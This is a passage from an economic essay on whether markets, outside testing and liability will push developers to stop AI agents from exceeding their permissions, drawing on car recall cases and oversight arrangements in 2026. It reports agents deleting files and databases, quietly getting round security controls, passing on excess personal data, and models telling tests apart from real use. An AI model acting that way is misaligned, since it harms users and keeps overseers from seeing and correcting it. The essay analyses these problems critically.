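*a*₁*t*₁ + *a*₂*t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂).

An hour of work takes the same effort on either task, so the developer spends every hour on the task that pays more, and has a reason to do both only if *a*₁ = *a*₂. When customers can't observe obedience, *a*₂ is close to zero and the developer spends no time on the agent's permissions. Stronger demand for agents that finish tasks raises *a*₁ but does not increase *t*₂.

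Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should weaken the reward for a measurable task if it competes for attention with tasks that are hard to measure. Sometimes the best contract is a flat wage, even when good measures exist for part of the job. An employer can do this, but customers can't, because no customer can commit the others to stop paying for faster agents. An AI company could, however, put a separate team whose pay doesn't depend on sales in charge of agents' permissions. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's finding that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The two also treat constraints as a substitute for rewards. For an agent, that means restricting which accounts it can reach, which works whether or not anyone can measure its obedience.

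The argument weakens if the two kinds of work help each other. An agent that follows instructions closely may both finish more tasks and overstep less, so customers who pay for task completion would also get some restraint. But people can also fake a measure. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

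### Why a rival may keep quiet

One objection is that an honest company could tell customers what is wrong with its competitors' products. Carl Shapiro, whose work on reputation supports the more hopeful view, made a similar argument in 1995. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, a 2006 paper by the economists Gabaix and Laibson, explains why the honest company might not tell them.

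Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a hotel room that costs Hilton $100 to provide. Guests don't think about extras when they book, but end up paying $20 for parking, phone calls and room service, which cost Hilton nothing. Competition therefore pushes the advertised price down to $80. An imaginary rival called Transparent charges $100 with free extras, and warns travellers about Hilton's charges. Travellers who hear the warning realise they can avoid those charges by bringing a mobile phone and taking a taxi, an inconvenience worth $10. Hilton now costs them $90 in all, still less than Transparent's $100. The warning helps the guests and hurts Hilton, but Transparent gains no customers. They call this the "curse of debiasing", and it applies even if advertising is free.

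They give printers as a real example. Over a printer's life, its ink can cost ten times as much as the printer itself, yet in a survey they cite, only 3% of owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the machine.

Much the same could happen with agents. Suppose a careless company sells an agent for $80 and a careful one charges $100. The careful company advertises that its rival's agent deletes files. Some customers respond by keeping the cheaper agent and making backups, at a cost of $10 in time and storage. The careful company has then paid for an advertisement that led these customers to protect themselves instead of switching.

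This depends on the customer having an easy way to avoid the harm. A backup doesn't protect against an agent that quietly gets around a security control. In that case, the careful company has more to gain from warning customers, but the warning is harder to believe because customers can't check either product. The company may also be unsure whether its own agent is any better.

Gabaix and Laibson's result holds only if enough customers don't think about what the seller has left out. Fully rational customers would assume the worst about anything a company hid, so every company with something better to report would report it. Large businesses that buy agents may well reason like this and demand test results. But customers can infer something from a seller's silence only if they know the seller has the information. A company that never measured how often its agent oversteps can truthfully say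 it has no figures.

### The seller's choice in numbers

The figures here are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose a company can remove a hazard from its agent for $100 per customer or hide it for $5. If customers discover a hidden hazard, the company loses $500 per customer in cancelled subscriptions and damages. With a probability *q* of discovery, hiding costs

5 + 500*q*

on average. At a 10% chance of discovery this comes to $55, so hiding is cheaper than removal. At 30% it is $155, and removal is cheaper. The two cost the same when 5 + 500*q* = 100, which gives *q* = 19%.

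Doubling the cost of discovery to $1,000 lowers the break-even chance to 9.5%. At a 10% chance of discovery, hiding now costs $105, slightly more than removal. But each percentage point the company cuts from that chance now saves it $10 instead of $5. If it could cut the chance from 10% to 4% by spending another $40 on concealment, hiding would cost $85, less than removal.

| Choice | Cost if discovery costs $500 | Cost if discovery costs $1,000 |
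|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | $100 | $100 |
| Hide it (10% chance of discovery) | $55 | $105 |
| Hide it better (4% chance of discovery) | $65 | $85 |

The extra concealment isn't worth buying with the smaller loss, but it is the cheapest choice with the larger one. Although the heavier punishment makes removing the hazard more attractive than ordinary hiding, the company responds by hiding it better.

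A still heavier punishment would eventually work, provided the company can't reduce the chance of discovery any further. At a 4% chance, removal becomes the cheapest choice once discovery costs more than $1,375. But a start-up worth $1,000 per customer would go bankrupt before losing that much, so any punishment beyond $1,000 wouldn't affect its decision. Raising the chance of discovery avoids this problem. If the company couldn't get it below 20%, removal would be cheapest even at the original $500.

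This result can follow even if nobody at the company does the calculation. A manager who compares two versions of an agent by complaints and development costs will tend to prefer the one that hides its faults cheaply, perhaps without knowing that it has faults.

### When the argument fails

Hiding a fault usually takes the cooperation of several people, and any of them may talk. If each person who knows has a 0.5% chance of exposing the fault in a given year, independently of the others, then *n* people expose it with probability

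1 − 0.995^*n*.

For five people this is about 2.5%. For 43 it passes 19%, the break-even point in the first example, even if customers never notice anything themselves. Leaks therefore defeat the argument where concealment is deliberate and involves many engineers, managers and lawyers. They do little where a developer trains an agent until complaints stop and no one inside knows that the agent has only become harder to catch.

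Removal can also become the better choice over time. Suppose the chance of discovery is 10% each year, and the company must spend $5 a year to keep the hazard hidden. Hiding it for one year costs $55, as before. Over two years, the chance of discovery rises to 19% and the total cost to about $105, so any company that expects to have the same hazard for two years or more does better to remove it. This is a serious objection for long-lived products, but a weaker one for a company that replaces its model every few months, particularly if each new model needs the repair again.

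Removal is sometimes cheap. If it cost $40, the break-even chance of discovery would fall from 19% to 7%. One software change can reach every customer, and Figma probably spent little to disable the design feature that copied Apple's weather app. Removal costs more when the unwanted behaviour comes from the same training that makes the agent good at its work. The company may then lose sales by removing the behaviour, or be unable to tell whether it has succeeded.

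Finally, stronger competition doesn't always encourage misconduct. Thanassoulis (2023), in *Competition and Misconduct*, describes misconduct in both crowded and concentrated markets. Thousands of British firms were active when sellers pushed unsuitable payment protection insurance on borrowers, while a panel of no more than 18 banks set the Libor interest rate, which some of them manipulated. In his model, managers weigh the profit from misconduct against their own discomfort at the harm and the penalty they expect. If a new competitor takes some of their customers and prices stay the same, all three shrink by the same proportion, so behaviour doesn't change.

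But prices tend to change. Where products are interchangeable, companies cut prices to win customers back. They then have less profit to lose if caught, so the penalty deters them less and misconduct rises. Companies with loyal customers in a niche may raise prices instead, which gives them more to lose, so misconduct falls. On this model, Hendrycks's fear of competition applies more to cheap general-purpose agents than to specialised ones whose customers would pay a premium to stay.

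The result also depends on how the misconduct feels to the people involved. Thanassoulis finds that in markets with many small firms, firms avoid acts that provoke instinctive revulsion, because no single firm would gain enough to overcome it. He suggests that money laundering may provoke this revulsion and that selling people unsuitable products may not. Picking the version of an agent that draws fewer complaints is even less likely to trouble anyone, since it looks like ordinary product improvement.

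## The view that outside testing and liability decide the outcome

The first two views disagree mainly about how often faults come to light, while the third concerns what brings them to light. Its defenders expect markets to remove the hazards that somebody can both detect and trace to a product, and sellers to hide the rest or never deal with them. Detection and tracing depend largely on people other than the buyer, such as inspectors, accident investigators and judges.

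### Transport and social media

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. After a crash, it is fairly easy to establish whether the vehicle failed, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Critics blame social media's recommendation algorithms, which are also a kind of AI, for many social ills, but researchers still dispute the evidence. A parent whose teenager has become miserable can't show that an app was responsible, or which app it was. Competition from TikTok also pushed other platforms to fill their feeds with more recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces arguably failed here and regulators were slow to act.

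They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Agents can resemble both. When an agent deletes a database, the loss is sudden and a log probably records what happened. But if an agent gives online shops slightly more of its owner's personal data than each purchase requires, and a fraudster uses that data two years later, the owner has little reason to suspect the agent.

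According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many harms from AI fall on people who never bought the product. A company that holds back a model for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful competitor.

The earlier example of a seller's choice shows how much tracing matters. Removing the hazard cost $100 per customer, hiding it cost $5, and discovery cost the company $500. But a customer who notices missing files and blames a faulty disk does the company no harm. Let *q* be the chance that the customer notices the harm, and *a* the chance that a customer who notices it traces it to the agent. Hiding then costs

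5 + 500*qa*

on average. If *q* is 40% and *a* is 25%, this comes to $55, so hiding is cheaper than removal. If *a* rises to 60%, perhaps because the agent now keeps a log that it cannot edit, hiding costs $125 and removal is cheaper, although customers notice no more harm than before.

Cars are easy to trace partly because governments introduced number plates, registration and accident reports. Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor note that people in the early decades of motoring did not think of safety as the manufacturer's responsibility. Hadfield and Koh write that AI agents have no comparable system of identity and registration. A shop that receives an order from an agent may not know who built the agent or who sent it. One possible remedy is to require anyone who lets an agent make contracts to register it to a person or company legally accountable for its actions. Public records of agents'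 past behaviour would also help. However, someone would have to decide whether a single accidental breach should bar an agent permanently, and some agents might be able to erase or falsify their records.

### Why silence does not give sellers away

Outside testing would matter less if sellers disclosed their products' faults themselves. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why sellers might have to.

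Suppose three companies, A, B and C, sell agents that overstep at different rates. Customers would pay $90 for A's agent, $60 for B's and $30 for C's if they could tell them apart, but they know only that there is one of each. Each company knows how often its own agent oversteps and can prove it at no cost.

If all three publish nothing, customers pay the average, $60. Company A can earn more by publishing its figures and charging $90. Customers then know that the other two agents are worth $45 on average, so B publishes as well and charges $60. Company C gains nothing by publishing, but customers can infer that its agent is the worst.

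*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the research on this process, which economists call unraveling. Unraveling doesn't depend on competition, because even a monopolist would have to disclose if customers were suspicious of its silence. If the theory held in practice, laws that force companies to disclose would waste money.

In practice, many sellers don't voluntarily disclose the quality of what they sell. Restaurants, for example, seldom displayed their hygiene reports until the law required it. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the theory, and several look doubtful for AI agents.

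The assumption that proof is free is the easiest to test on the example. Suppose each company needs a $20 audit before customers will believe its figures. Company A still gains by publishing, since $90 less $20 is more than $60. But B would be left with $40 after the audit, and it can charge $45 by saying nothing. So B and C both keep quiet, and customers pay $15 too much for C's agent. But Boyan Jovanovic showed in 1982 that forcing everyone to disclose is wasteful if the cost of proof is the only obstacle. Here it would mean spending $40 on two more audits, mostly to move $15 from C to B.

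Customers must also know how good the available products are. Cigarette companies were reluctant to publish the long-term harm of smoking, even though some cigarettes were less harmful than others, because the figures would have put people off every brand. A company that advertises an agent which oversteps only once in 200 tasks may likewise alert customers to a problem they had never considered. Two close rivals may also both keep quiet because they might have to compete harder on price if customers could easily compare quality. And a company with good figures this year may fear that customers will expect figures for the next model, which could be worse. That fear is probably stronger in an industry that replaces its products every few months.

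Unraveling also requires customers to be suspicious of silence. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants with private information chose whether to reveal it to others. They revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. Someone whose agent quietly bypasses security controls gets no such feedback, whereas a diner who gets ill may learn to distrust a restaurant that hides its hygiene report.

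Compulsory disclosure solves some of these problems but creates others. Jin, Luca and Martin ran a second experiment, *Complex Disclosure* (2022), in which participants had to report their information truthfully but could choose how complicated to make the report. They chose a complex report more than half the time, and benefited because readers made systematic mistakes. Some readers seemed not to realise that the complexity might be deliberate, or overestimated their ability to understand complex reports. An AI company could similarly make a truthful safety report hard to understand by making it 300 pages long.

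A company can also avoid publishing bad results by not looking for them. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose whatever it found. Others improve the published figure without improving the service. Report cards on results may encourage hospitals to avoid the sickest patients. The maker of an agent could similarly test it only on tidy folders and clear instructions.

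### What a partial label can do

A label that measures only part of a product's quality can still help buyers. Erlei and colleagues, whose participants learned little about AI systems from experience alone, also tested labels. Each of the 330 participants made 30 decisions: ten about whether a skin image showed cancer, ten about loan applications and ten about whether hotel reviews were genuine. They could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and earned 30 coins for each correct answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time.

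Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. All the good systems and a third of the bad ones had high accuracy scores. The high-scoring bad systems represented those that do well on benchmarks but badly in real use because their training data are poor. Some participants saw the accuracy scores, and others saw no information about quality.

| Bad systems out of ten | Bad systems with a high score | Share of high scorers that were bad | Extra correct answers per ten decisions with the label |
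|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 in 8 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 in 3 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 in 4 | 0.3 (could be chance) |

Participants did better with the label because they avoided the low scorers when they delegated. The label did not make them delegate more often. The researchers estimated that the benefit was large enough to offset a doubling of bad systems from three to six. When nine systems were bad, though, most of the high scorers were bad, and the label made no clear difference.

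Another group faced nine bad systems but also saw the quality of the training data, so they could always identify the one good system. They gave about three more correct answers per ten decisions than the group with no information, but they delegated only 58% of their decisions and gave up roughly a fifth of what they could have earned. Erlei and colleagues suggest that these participants overrated their own judgement, distrusted AI or wanted to stay in control.

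The experiment probably makes labels look better than they would be in a real market, because the sellers could not respond to them. If the makers of six bad systems all learned to score well on the accuracy test, every system would have a high score and the label would be useless. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar gap between scores and reliability in language models that researchers had trained to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models.

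For an agent, the equivalent of the accuracy score is the share of tasks it completes, and the hidden quality is whether it stayed within its permissions while doing so. A separate obedience score would help, but it would also cover only the situations in the test. The same is true of any published score, including crash-test ratings for cars and the cheating rates for agents that the security start-up Gray Swan began publishing in December 2026.

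### Who chooses the tester

Whoever produces these scores may have reasons to be lenient. Bond issuers choose and pay the agency that rates them, so an agency that gives harsh ratings may lose business. Dranove and Jin discuss four possible remedies and find that none is reliable.

Competition between testers can make things worse, because sellers can shop around for a favorable result. If an agent oversteps five times in every thousand tasks, three honest testers might report three, five and seven. A company that publishes only the lowest figure gives customers a false impression, even though no tester was biased.

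Concern for its reputation can make a tester more careful, depending on whose good opinion it needs. A garage that inspects cars for excess emissions may attract more customers by being known for easy passes. Many local authorities therefore send in cars anonymously to check the inspectors. This is the third remedy, outside supervision, and it leaves the problem of who supervises the supervisors. Simply making testers disclose their conflicts of interest can backfire, because consumers don't discount the advice enough and some advisers feel freer to exaggerate after disclosing them.

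The last remedy is to have buyers, rather than sellers, pay for the tests. But buyers can often get much of the benefit without paying, for example by choosing the restaurant with the longest queue instead of buying a guidebook. Popularity is a poor guide to an agent's obedience, since other customers can't judge it either. That should make independent tests of agents more valuable, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will pay for them.

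### The dispute over product liability

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay when its product injures a customer. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, doubt that it is worth the cost for widely sold products such as cars and medicines. They accept that liability can make products safer, raise the prices of risky ones and compensate victims, but they count only what it adds to the effects of market pressure, safety regulation and ordinary insurance. For every dollar victims receive, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. Researchers had studied several widely sold products and found no measurable gain in safety from liability for any of them.

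They find the case for liability stronger for products that sell in small numbers, because buyers and regulators watch those products less closely. They also find it stronger when a company harms people who aren't its customers. For example, fishermen who lose their catch to an oil spill can't punish the oil company by buying elsewhere.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that Polinsky and Shavell offer far too little evidence for giving up a whole body of law. They describe that evidence as anecdotes about falling sales, a few inconclusive studies and some economic theory, and they doubt that any area of law could pass such a test. They also accuse the pair of trusting markets and regulators too much, and of ignoring the principle that someone wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold its maker to account. Goldberg and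 Zipursky concede that liability law is expensive and sometimes unpredictable, but would fix those faults one at a time.

The two sides partly disagree about what the law is for, and no study of accident rates could settle that. On safety, Polinsky and Shavell's doubts about liability for popular products depend on the assumption that faults in such products attract attention. One of their examples is the painkiller Tylenol, which lost most of its market share in 1982 after someone poisoned capsules in the Chicago area and seven people died. Few product hazards are that visible, and an agent with millions of users may still overstep in ways that attract no attention, so these doubts don't easily apply to it.

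But victims can't sue over harm they haven't noticed, so liability doesn't help with the best-hidden hazards either. Liability helps most when people notice the damage but can't prove its cause, because a lawsuit lets their lawyers demand the company's internal documents, which can reveal the hazard.

Existing law also leaves it unclear who is liable for unwanted autonomy. Hadfield and Koh explain that the law seldom holds people liable for events they could neither foresee nor control. When one person acts for another, the person giving the instructions is normally liable only for actions within the authority they gave or appeared to give. An overstep is by definition outside the authority actually given. If an agent harms a third party, its owner may therefore say that nobody authorised the action, and its developer that nobody could have foreseen it. Bengio and colleagues add that responsibility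 may be spread across the model's developer, the company that built the application, the business that deployed it and the user.

Developers will find it harder to plead ignorance as evidence accumulates. Anthropic and OpenAI have already found oversteps in their own internal traffic, so neither could easily claim to be surprised that agents sometimes get round security controls. As with compulsory disclosure, a company liable only for what it could have foreseen may prefer not to investigate, unless courts also hold it responsible for what a reasonable investigation would have found.

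### Arrangements for AI agents in December 2026

Several schemes now exist or are about to start. Some make it more likely that someone will find an overstep, while others only increase what the company loses afterwards.

| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on detection | Effect on the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR staff inside Anthropic | Announced in October | Raises it | Damage to reputation if they publish |
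| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Agreed in November | Raises it within an agreed scope | Damage to reputation if they publish |
| Outside auditors at six companies | Due by 31 December | Unclear until standards exist | None directly |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products marketed after 9 December | Little, but makes a known harm easier to trace | Raises it |
| US Federal Trade Commission probe | Under way | Raises it for the agency | Could raise it |
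| Insurance | Some insurers exclude AI, others sell cover | Raises it where insurers test first | Cover lowers it for the insured company |

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the closest access. Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Such access could reveal oversteps that otherwise only the developer would see. It may also let METR observe models during ordinary work, which is useful because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. But unlike a bank regulator, METR has no legal power to order changes. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

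*Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes similar agreements between OpenAI and METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay of a few months could last until the model has been replaced. During that time OpenAI might fix a fault the assessors found, but customers could not consider it when choosing an agent. The assessors also work within an agreed scope, so they may not examine cases outside it where an agent exceeds its authority.

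Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year under a voluntary accord they signed with the White House in September (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they know what to check. The companies hire their own auditors, which creates the same conflict of interest as in bond ratings, where issuers hire the agencies that rate them. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting services, and after Enron's collapse the US financial regulator banned accounting firms from doing both for the same client.

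The Federal Trade Commission can compel a company to hand over evidence. CBS News (2026) writes in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency reportedly asked both companies for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. It is using its existing powers over unfair and deceptive practices. A deception case requires a misleading claim, so a company might respond by promising less about its agents without changing how they behave. The agency could still bring an unfairness case, but it would have to show substantial harm that customers could not reasonably have avoided. Lost files might not meet that test if customers could have backed them up.

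The new European rules mainly determine who pays for harm. Directive 2024/2853 replaces a law from 1985 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Agents on sale before then generally remain under the old rules. Victims still have to notice the harm themselves, but the directive makes it easier to prove what caused it. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely.

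The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but excludes data used for professional purposes and purely financial losses. Jason Lemkin's database and William Baude's lecture notes were professional data, and the journalist who received $31 worth of eggs lost only money. None of the three could have claimed under the directive even if they had lived in Europe. A breach of privacy alone doesn't qualify either, so the maker of an agent that quietly passes on personal data may owe nothing under these rules. Victims of such losses have to rely on contracts and other laws. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but abandoned it in 2025.

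Insurers have sometimes done the testing themselves. In 1894 American fire insurers set up the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical fittings for a fee. Insurers had to pay for the fires, so they had reason to find dangerous wiring before it was installed. A few companies now apply the idea to AI. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy from the start-up Armilla. The insurer first assesses how well a system performs, then pays for certain losses if performance later falls below that level, so an agent that has always overstepped at the same rate might never trigger a payment.

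Other insurers would rather avoid the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion leaves the loss with the business that uses the agent, so the business may demand test results before buying it. A business with cover has less reason to ask for them, unless its premium depends on how the agent performs in tests.

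## Car recalls: whether penalties remove defects or delay the news

American carmakers have had to report safety defects since 1966, which makes cars a good test of the three views. A maker that finds one must tell the road safety agency, NHTSA, within five working days, then write to the owners and offer a free repair.

In a recall, the carmaker pays for parts and labour, and often faces lawsuits and bad press. Most of these consequences begin when it announces the defect. A company that discovers a fault therefore has a reason to keep it out of future models, but may also have a reason to say nothing about the cars it has already sold.

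### General Motors' ignition switch

From the 2003 model year, General Motors (GM) built several small cars, including the Saturn Ion and later the Chevrolet Cobalt, with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the key out of the "Run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the steering and brakes lost power assistance, and the front airbags might not inflate in a crash.

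The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* describes how an engineer approved the switch even though the prototype was too weak to meet GM's own specification. Customers and journalists experienced stalls in 2004 and 2005. GM considered a repair but rejected even a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar per car. In June 2005 it told the public that the stalls were not a safety problem.

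The engineers who studied the stalls may have believed this. Valukas (2014), the lawyer GM hired to investigate the delay, told the Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* that they did not understand that turning the key also disabled the airbags. They therefore argued about whether any repair was worth its cost. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, called his investigation a corporate defence and wrote that GM's own reports of deaths and injuries had revealed the danger as early as 2004.

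In 2006 the engineer who had approved the weak switch authorised a stronger one but left the part number unchanged. This made newer cars safer but helped to hide the defect in older ones. Investigators saw very different accident records before and after the 2008 model year, and couldn't explain the difference because the part number was the same. When they asked the engineer, he told them he had never changed the switch.

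Drivers could notice a stall, which made that part of the fault an experience good. They could not discover the airbag problem without crashing, and even then a family would know only that an airbag had not deployed, which is normal in some kinds of crash. Someone had to compare crashes or examine the switch to trace the failure to it. Valukas testified that people outside GM had connected the switch to the airbags by 2007. One of them was a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal crash.

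A lawsuit exposed the change in 2013, when an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took apart switches from different years and found that they didn't match. GM took another ten months to announce a recall. By February 2014, according to the Justice Department, some GM staff had known for about 20 months that the switch could disable the airbags. They had kept their inquiry "offline", outside the normal recall process. For about a year of that time, dealers sold used cars with GM certificates stating that the ignition systems met all safety standards.

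GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths and paid another 275 people for injuries, as CNNMoney (2015) reported. Three months earlier, the company had acknowledged only 15 deaths. According to a Reuters report in the Gulf Times, GM's total costs passed $2 billion, including $900 million that it forfeited to the government.

Given these figures, it is hard to argue that the penalty was too small. The recall grew to more than 2 million cars within weeks, so the better key would have cost GM two or three million dollars. Even if the key had prevented only half of the later costs, it would have been worth making if the chance of discovery was above about 0.3%. If Valukas is right, the engineers rejected the key because they didn't know there was anything dangerous, and a larger fine would not have changed that.

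### Takata's airbags

Takata, a Japanese parts supplier, knew more about what it was hiding. It made airbag inflators, the metal canisters that fill the bag with gas, and from the late 1990s it used ammonium nitrate as the propellant. Years of heat and moisture can degrade this chemical so that it burns too fast, bursts the canister and sprays metal at the people in the car.

Takata admitted that from about 2000 it knew some inflators did not meet carmakers' specifications and that some had ruptured in tests. It sent the carmakers reports that left out the ruptures. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Takata Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $1 Billion* adds that executives routinely discussed the falsification by email. They kept withholding the true data after inflators began killing drivers, and the company disciplined nobody until 2015.

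The airbag inflator supplier's direct customers were carmakers, which set their own specifications and employed engineers. They were about as expert as buyers can be, but they still relied on the supplier's data. Drivers had even less information, because an inflator is sealed inside the car and works only once, in a crash that may come ten years after the purchase.

A burst inflator leaves a clearer sign of a defect than an airbag that never opens. When Hien Tran died after a crash in Florida in 2014, the wounds in her neck looked so unlike crash injuries that detectives suspected a stabbing. A recall letter for her Honda arrived about a week later. Honda had first recalled about 4,000 cars over the inflators in 2008, and the recalls grew as more inflators burst.

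Takata's biggest customer, Honda, eventually punished it. In November 2015, seven years after Honda's first recall, Honda announced that it would stop using Takata's front airbag inflators because it had found evidence of manipulated test data. Takata reached a settlement with NHTSA at the same time. In 2017 Takata agreed to pay $1 billion, including $850 million for carmakers' recall costs and $125 million for injured people. It filed for bankruptcy five months later.

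The inflators have killed at least 28 people in the United States and injured more than 400, according to Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026). Market selection did remove Takata, but only after its faulty inflators were in more than 100 million vehicles from two dozen carmakers.

### Why recalls come in clusters

GM and Takata are extreme cases, and we know about them because somebody caught them. Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Hiding in the Herd*, looked for delay in ordinary recalls. They studied 3,117 American car recalls from 1966 to 2013 and found that 73% occurred in clusters. Typically, after 16 days without a recall, one company, the leader, announced one, and an average of 7.6 more followed over the next 34 days or so.

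They identified the clusters with a Hawkes process, a model that seismologists also use for earthquakes and aftershocks. In this model, each recall temporarily raises the chance of recalls by other companies. The expected number of recalls per day at time *t* is

λ(*t*) = μ + θe^(−ω(*t* − *t*₁)) + θe^(−ω(*t* − *t*₂)) + …

Here μ is the background rate, *t*₁, *t*₂, … are the dates of competitors' earlier recalls, θ is the jump each recall causes, and ω determines how quickly the jump fades. Suppose the background rate is 0.05 recalls per day, or one every 20 days, and a competitor's recall doubles it to 0.1. If the jump halves every week, the rate falls to 0.075 after one week and 0.0625 after two. Another recall during that time adds its own jump. The researchers fitted the model to the recall dates and estimated which recalls were part of the background rate and which an earlier recall had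 triggered.

The stock market penalty for a leading recall was up to 67% larger than for a following one. It was larger still when a long time had passed since the previous cluster, and followers that waited until late in a cluster lost some of their advantage. But leading recalls cost companies only about 0.9% of their value on average in the first week, or $270 million for a company worth $30 billion, and the loss faded within about a month.

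Mukherjee and colleagues also built a mathematical model of two companies that each know of a defect. A simplified version shows why they might wait. Suppose the first company to announce loses *L* and a company that follows loses only *F*. Waiting a month costs *C* in injury claims and legal risk, and there is a chance *r* that the other company goes first in that time. Waiting for a month and then announcing is cheaper than announcing now if

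*C* + *rF* + (1 − *r*)*L* < *L*, or *C* < *r*(*L* − *F*).

If *L* is $250 million, *F* is $150 million and *r* is 20%, waiting pays as long as it costs less than $20 million. Once the other company has announced, the second company has no reason to wait, so it follows at once. *C* includes only the harm that somebody traces to the company. A defect like GM's, which killed people in crashes that looked ordinary, could keep *C* low for years.

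The clusters may have other explanations. Several carmakers may have bought the same faulty part, as they did from Takata. Shared parts can't explain most of the clusters, though, because in 185 of the 266, none of the later recalls involved the same type of component as the first. In August 2017, for example, Ford recalled cars over leaky fuel tank valves, and within days Honda recalled cars over a fuel tank and Chrysler over an oil hose. NHTSA may also press several companies at once. Or a recall may prompt engineers at other companies to check their own cars, in which case the clusters would be a sign of faster recalls, not delay.

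The 73% figure is also less striking because the 266 clusters together lasted about 9,000 days, roughly half of the 48 years. If recalls were spread evenly, half of them would have fallen within the clusters. In a separate check, the chance of another recall was only 2 to 8% higher on each of the 15 days after a recall.

These data don't show when each company learned of its defect, so the delay is inferred from the clusters and the share prices. *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (Roddel, 2021) reports that the researchers want NHTSA to collect that date, as the Food and Drug Administration does for drugs and medical devices. Their explanation is plausible because GM's staff did hold back a recall while they prepared how to present it. But there is no evidence that GM's staff were waiting for a competitor.

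### Whether investors punish the defect or the delay

Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether investors punish recalls at all. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) estimated that shareholders lost much more from drug and car recalls than the repairs and replacements cost, and that competitors' shares fell too. The extra loss would strongly support the reputation model, because it would represent customers whom investors expected the company to lose.

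Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls, corrected what they considered errors in the choice and dating of events, and found little evidence of significant losses for either the recalling company or its competitors. A brief dip like the one Mukherjee and colleagues measured suggests that investors react to recalls but soon stop expecting much lasting damage from a typical one.

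Companies would have less reason to delay a recall if investors punished the delay more than the recall itself. *Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?* (Eilert, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2017) found that the stock market punishes slow recalls. It also found that carmakers took longer to recall cars when the problem was more severe, although this was less true of brands with a strong reputation for reliability or a recent severe recall.

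Both findings about share prices can be true. Eilert and colleagues measured delay from the opening of a government investigation, which investors can follow. GM's shareholders didn't know about its 20 months of silence, so they could not punish the delay. Investors therefore seem to give companies a reason to act quickly once a regulator opens an investigation, but a much weaker reason to disclose a defect before then.

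### How car buyers respond

Buyers sometimes react to recalls. *Testing the Impact of Recalls on the Demand for Automobiles* (Crafton, Hoffer and Reilly, 1981) found that severe recalls briefly reduced sales of the affected model. *The Liability of Good Reputation* (Rhee and Haunschild, 2006) studied American recalls from 1975 to 1999 and found that carmakers with better reputations lost more market share after a recall, probably because customers had expected more of them.

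This result complicates the view that reputation keeps sellers honest. A company with a good reputation should take the most care to avoid defects because it has the most to lose from them, but once a defect exists, it also has the most to lose by announcing it.

A recall's effect on sales can be brief. Toyota's American sales fell 16% in January 2010, compared with a year earlier, after it recalled millions of cars over pedals that could stick and stopped selling eight models. By March it was offering interest-free loans, and sales were 41% higher than a year before. GM recalled about 27 million vehicles in the United States in 2014 and still sold about 5% more than in 2013. Its customers may have reasoned that a new car did not contain the defective switch, since GM had stopped making the Cobalt in 2010. But they could still have punished GM for its ten-year delay by buying from another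 carmaker.

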